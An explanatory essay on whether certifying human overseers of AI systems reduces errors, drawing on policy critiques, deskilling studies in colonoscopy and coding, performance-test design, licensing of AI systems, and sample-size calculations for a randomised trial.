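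Suppose an organisation puts 10,000 cases a year through an AI that gets 2% of its outputs wrong. If overseers catch half the errors, they miss 100 a year. If certification raises the detection rate to 60%, they miss 80. But if managers now feel safe enough to send 15,000 cases through the AI, overseers miss 120. A 25% increase in cases is enough to cancel the gain.

Whether the organisation has done more harm depends on how accurately the extra 5,000 cases were handled before. If staff working without AI made 20 errors per 1,000, total errors across all 15,000 cases fall from 200 to 120. If they made only two per 1,000, total errors rise from 110 to 120, even though every reviewer has improved. An evaluation of certification should therefore count errors across all the organisation's cases, including those that were not yet going through the AI at the start. Crashes should be counted per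 student as well as per licensed driver for the same reason.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. This lets agencies adopt faulty systems and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

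Green cites a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A course in comparing faces might have helped the detective reject the match, but it would not have held anyone accountable for the decision to buy and use such a system.

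Green argues that even reliable oversight would still shift responsibility away from the agency's leaders and the vendor. A certificate could make that shift easier. If an uncertified clerk misses an error, people may ask why the agency gave the clerk the job, but if the clerk has passed an official exam, the agency can say that it did its part. Green compares this to road safety, where blaming crashes on drivers hides the role of carmakers and traffic engineers.

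*Humanwashing* (2026) has since applied the argument to AI developers who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

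The main reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several others, such as keeping a service running when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and making sure someone is accountable. A person who has lost a welfare benefit may reasonably want an official to listen and explain, even one who is no more accurate than the algorithm. Green also accepts that some decisions need human judgement and doesn't propose leaving them to algorithms.

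This reply is convincing only if the reviewer can change the outcome. An official who listens politely but has to confirm the algorithm's decision does little for anyone's dignity, and is accountable only as someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of just placing a person in it. An exam can't give a reviewer authority, so even people who value human review for these other reasons should want more than a certificate.

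Green's pessimism about training has weaker support. It rests partly on research that found automation bias persists after training, but a bias can weaken without disappearing. Later experiments, including those with the warning about wrong tissue labels and the lessons on photographs of traffic lights, found that people could learn to use an AI's advice better. Green calls the room for improvement an open empirical question. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, then win public approval before using the algorithm. A certificate would fit this arrangement if there were evidence that its holders catch more errors.

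### Attendance, knowledge or performance

A regulator can check oversight by using a checklist of requirements or by measuring what overseers do. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum give examples of what a checklist based on the AI Act might contain: that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much, that they have received adequate training, and that there is a stop button. The regulator could instead record whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

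A checklist works well for verifying that a stop button exists but poorly for verifying awareness or adequate training, because an auditor can only confirm that someone held a course. A certificate of attendance has the same weakness. Studies of other jobs suggest how much each kind of certificate is likely to reveal.

| Certificate | Closest evidence from other jobs |
|---|---|
| Attendance | Hospital staff who had just finished an annual security course clicked on phishing emails about as often as those who had taken it long before |
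| Knowledge exam | Doctors' exam scores predicted patient deaths, but drivers who learned more about their car's automation did not make better decisions about when to switch it off |
| Performance test | Baggage screeners' scores on fictional weapons predicted whether they found real banned items, but new drivers' scores on a hazard test did not predict crashes |

A performance test is the best of the three for an overseer, mainly because it can use the actual system and task. The hazard test shows that a high score doesn't guarantee better performance on the job, so whoever issues the certificate would still have to check that high scorers miss fewer errors at work.

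The test should set a limit on false alarms as well as a minimum detection rate, or an overseer could pass by rejecting everything. It also needs enough seeded errors. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and the test contains 20 errors. Someone who catches half of such errors on average has a 25% chance of passing, and someone who catches 70% has an 11% chance of failing. With 100 errors, these chances drop to about 3% and 1%. Retakes make it easier to pass by luck, since three attempts at the 20-error test give the weaker overseer a 58% chance of passing at least once.

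The best errors to use in the test are real mistakes the system has made, because overseers may learn to recognise invented ones. But both kinds include only errors that somebody already knows about. If an AI has more knowledge than anyone in the organisation, the test can't show whether overseers would catch mistakes nobody has recognised yet.

Langer, Lazar and Baum see other drawbacks to performance tests. They take money and expertise, so small firms might struggle to run them at all. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and some errors have no agreed definition. For example, two examiners could disagree about whether a ranking of job applicants is unfair, and therefore about whether the overseer should have rejected it. But without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The researchers suggest combining the methods, for instance by starting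 with a checklist and testing performance if the result is unclear.

A test of the person also leaves out much of what the job requires. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI that writes, defends and tests software, proposes measurements for several conditions of effective review:

- for competence, the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch without AI, measured periodically;
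- for time, how long reviews take compared with how long reviewers have;
- for information, whether the records of decisions have gaps in them;
- for independence, how often reviewers write down a judgement before seeing the AI's, and how often the two differ;
- for vigilance, whether the detection rate for seeded faults changes over time, and how the override rate compares with the AI's measured error rate.

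Competence is the only one of these that a reviewer could take to another employer as a certificate. The rest depend at least partly on the workplace, so an inspector would have to measure them there. The last comparison, between the override rate and the AI's error rate, is a useful warning sign because a reviewer who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing it. But matching rates are weak evidence that the reviewer catches errors. If an AI gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer overrides 5% of them at random, the rates match, but the reviewer catches only about one error in 20.

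Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that clients and regulators can see that an overseer has attended training but not whether they could correct the AI. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, thinks a provider can prove that its overseers have this ability only by promising to pay if its oversight fails. The promise would give the provider a reason to test its overseers properly. But clients can collect only if they discover the error, a court enforces the promise and the provider has enough money, so it would work best where clients would discover mistakes anyway.

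Licensing authorities have not finished adapting even the driving test to automation. To help them decide how to assess drivers who use an automated system, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud while supervising what seemed to be an automated car in real traffic jams. The assessors emphasised constant awareness of the traffic, which is something to test in the driver. They also emphasised being able to predict the system's behaviour, which is a requirement for the car.

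### How long should a certificate last?

An overseer may pass a test and later get worse because the AI has taken over the work that kept their skills up. The World Economic Forum article argues that better AI can weaken oversight in this way, by giving people fewer chances to practise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that beginners who rely on AI agents may never acquire the skills.

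The best-known measurement comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. According to Sánchez, the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

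There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections, which are that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have, that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

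*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
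|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate was almost the same after they had the AI as before, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from it.

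Across all 13 doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to about four percentage points after the AI period, which is smaller than the drop in Poland. However, the two studies counted different growths, and many of the Norwegian doctors used the AI for only about 100 procedures. Thirteen doctors are also too few to generalize from. Together, the studies make a large and rapid loss of skill look unlikely but do not rule out a smaller or slower one.

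Randomised experiments have found effects within minutes, although on much simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults in the United States solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot, which was then removed without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

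Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. They had probably practised less than the other group and may have been less willing to make an effort, especially as there was no penalty for wrong answers. The result is better evidence of what happens when people stop practising than of what happens to skills they have had for years. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that in another experiment, with 52 novice software engineers, those with access to AI were worse at reading and debugging code afterwards. Debugging is much closer than fractions to what an overseer of a coding agent has to do.

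A certificate should therefore expire, though the evidence doesn't show after how long. The right interval probably depends on how much of the underlying work overseers still do themselves. A radiologist who reads half of all scans without AI gets regular practice, but a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts does not. Scheduled work without the AI, which both the World Economic Forum article and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommend, could maintain and measure the skill.

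A new version of the model is a separate reason to retest overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often organisations should test after updates or changes of staff. Giving 50 overseers a two-hour test after each of four updates a year would take 400 working hours. To save time, an organisation could first test ten overseers on the new version's known errors, and retest the rest only if those ten do clearly worse than before.

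Seeding errors into ordinary work, as airports do with threat image projection, would make a fixed expiry date less important. Five seeded errors a week add up to 100 in 20 weeks, enough for a reasonably reliable score that reflects busy days as well as quiet ones. The certificate could then stay valid as long as the score does. It should also name the task and the system it covers, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that even experts rely on AI too much just outside their field, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

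### Licensing the system instead

If the AI does most of the work, perhaps it should be tested instead of the overseer. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists. The researcher Henry Liu made a similar proposal for self-driving cars. He said that companies ready for large-scale deployment should pass a basic test easily, and that passing would reduce resistance from cities (Fortune, 2024). He acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

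Testing methods of this kind are starting to appear. In June 2026, Germany's TÜV inspection organisations tried one on a Technical University of Munich research vehicle driving in ordinary Berlin traffic (All About Industries, 2026).

A single result from examining the system applies to every copy of it, whereas an employer has to test overseers one at a time. But every copy also shares the same weakness. A learner driver who copes with ten different junctions will probably cope with an eleventh, but software can fail in situations that seem only slightly different to people, as Uber's self-driving software did when a pedestrian crossed the road outside a marked crossing. An exam for an AI therefore has to include many more unusual situations than an exam for a person, and the developer must not know them in advance.

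Trust is also a doubtful goal for a licence. If the public trusts a licensed system more than its safety justifies, the licence will increase exposure in the same way as an overseer's certificate. A licence reduces harm only if some systems fail the exam and stay off the market, or if developers improve their systems to pass.

Licensing the AI alone also doesn't make sense when a person has the final say, because the result depends on how the two work together, and a more accurate AI could make its overseer less alert. An authority could instead test the AI, its interface and a sample of typical overseers together, and count the errors that get past all of them. That would be close to what Crootof and colleagues recommend. The licence would have to lapse whenever the organisation changed any part enough to affect the result, for example by doubling the number of cases per overseer.

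### A trial of certification and redesign

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned overseers or workplaces to certification. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same AI tool for finding brain bleeds. Researchers could randomly choose ten to certify their radiologists, ten to redesign the job, ten to do both and ten to carry on as usual. Certification would mean a course followed by a performance test, and only radiologists who passed could review the tool's output. The redesign might limit the number of scans per hour and require radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's. Certification and the redesign should cost about the same, so that a bigger budget can't explain why one worked better.

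Assigning individual radiologists instead of hospitals would require fewer people, but colleagues in different groups could talk to each other. Comparing only the radiologists who passed the test with everyone in another group would also bring back self-selection. Researchers can keep the intention-to-treat comparison by assigning whole hospitals and counting every error at each one, no matter who reviewed the scan. They would then also capture any benefit from keeping weak reviewers off the task and any harm from having too few reviewers.

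The number of errors needed depends on the size of the improvement. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates without and with the change, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level (two-sided) needs this many errors per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 60% to 70%, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 errors per group. If the AI gets 1% of its outputs wrong, overseers in each group would have to review 35,300 cases to encounter that many errors. If the researchers seed errors until 10% of the outputs are wrong, 3,530 cases are enough. Driver education trials had to wait for crashes, which is why they needed thousands of students.

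The formula assumes that each decision is independent, but decisions by the same reviewer resemble each other. To correct for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ measures how similar a reviewer's decisions are. If reviewers' detection rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points, ρ is roughly 0.1. If each reviewer sees 20 errors, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,024 errors and 52 reviewers instead of 353 errors and 18 reviewers.

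The same correction applies to hospitals. If their detection rates typically differ by about seven points, ρ is roughly 0.02. With 200 errors per hospital, the factor is almost 5 and each group needs about 1,760 errors, or nine hospitals, so ten hospitals per group would be just enough. Adding hospitals would help more than adding cases at the same hospitals.

Testing both changes in one trial saves some of this effort. If certification has the same effect in redesigned jobs as in ordinary ones, researchers can compare all 20 hospitals that certify with all 20 that do not, and use the same 40 hospitals to measure the effect of the redesign. Finding out whether the two changes strengthen or weaken each other takes about four times as many hospitals, if the difference to be detected is as large as the effect of either change.

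Seeding errors makes the trial feasible but may distort the result. Like baggage screeners, reviewers may miss more of what they rarely see. They may be more alert when one scan in ten contains an error than when one in 100 does, and they may also reject more correct outputs. Certification could then look useless because everyone was alert, or effective because the certified radiologists' skills had no time to fade. The researchers could check for this by seeding errors in 10% of scans at some hospitals and 2% at others, although at 2% each group would need 17,650 cases even before correcting for similar decisions. The software must also reveal and undo each seeded error before it can affect a patient.

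Seeded errors alone would not show that patients were better off. The researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of accepted scans for genuine errors, and record false alarms, delays and how many scans each hospital sends through the AI. If certified radiologists catch more seeded errors but miss just as many genuine ones, they have probably learned to pass the test rather than to spot the AI's mistakes.

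Some measurements should come months after certification. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing what people can still do after working with AI. People practise checking claims with an AI that gives its answer immediately, with one that shows evidence and asks for their own judgement first, or without AI. A fourth group spends the same time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone judges new claims without the AI, so nobody can succeed by remembering old answers. A trial of certified overseers could also use a delay and new cases, and repeat the test with and without AI after six months, a year and the first major update of the model.

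Trattner also warns against treating a statistically insignificant result as proof that two groups are equally good. Even with 353 independent errors per group, the margin of error for the difference between two detection rates would be about seven percentage points either way. A trial that found no difference between certified and uncertified hospitals could therefore rule out a gain of ten points, but not a gain of five. Before the trial starts, the researchers and the regulator should agree on the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of certification, and make the trial large enough to detect it.
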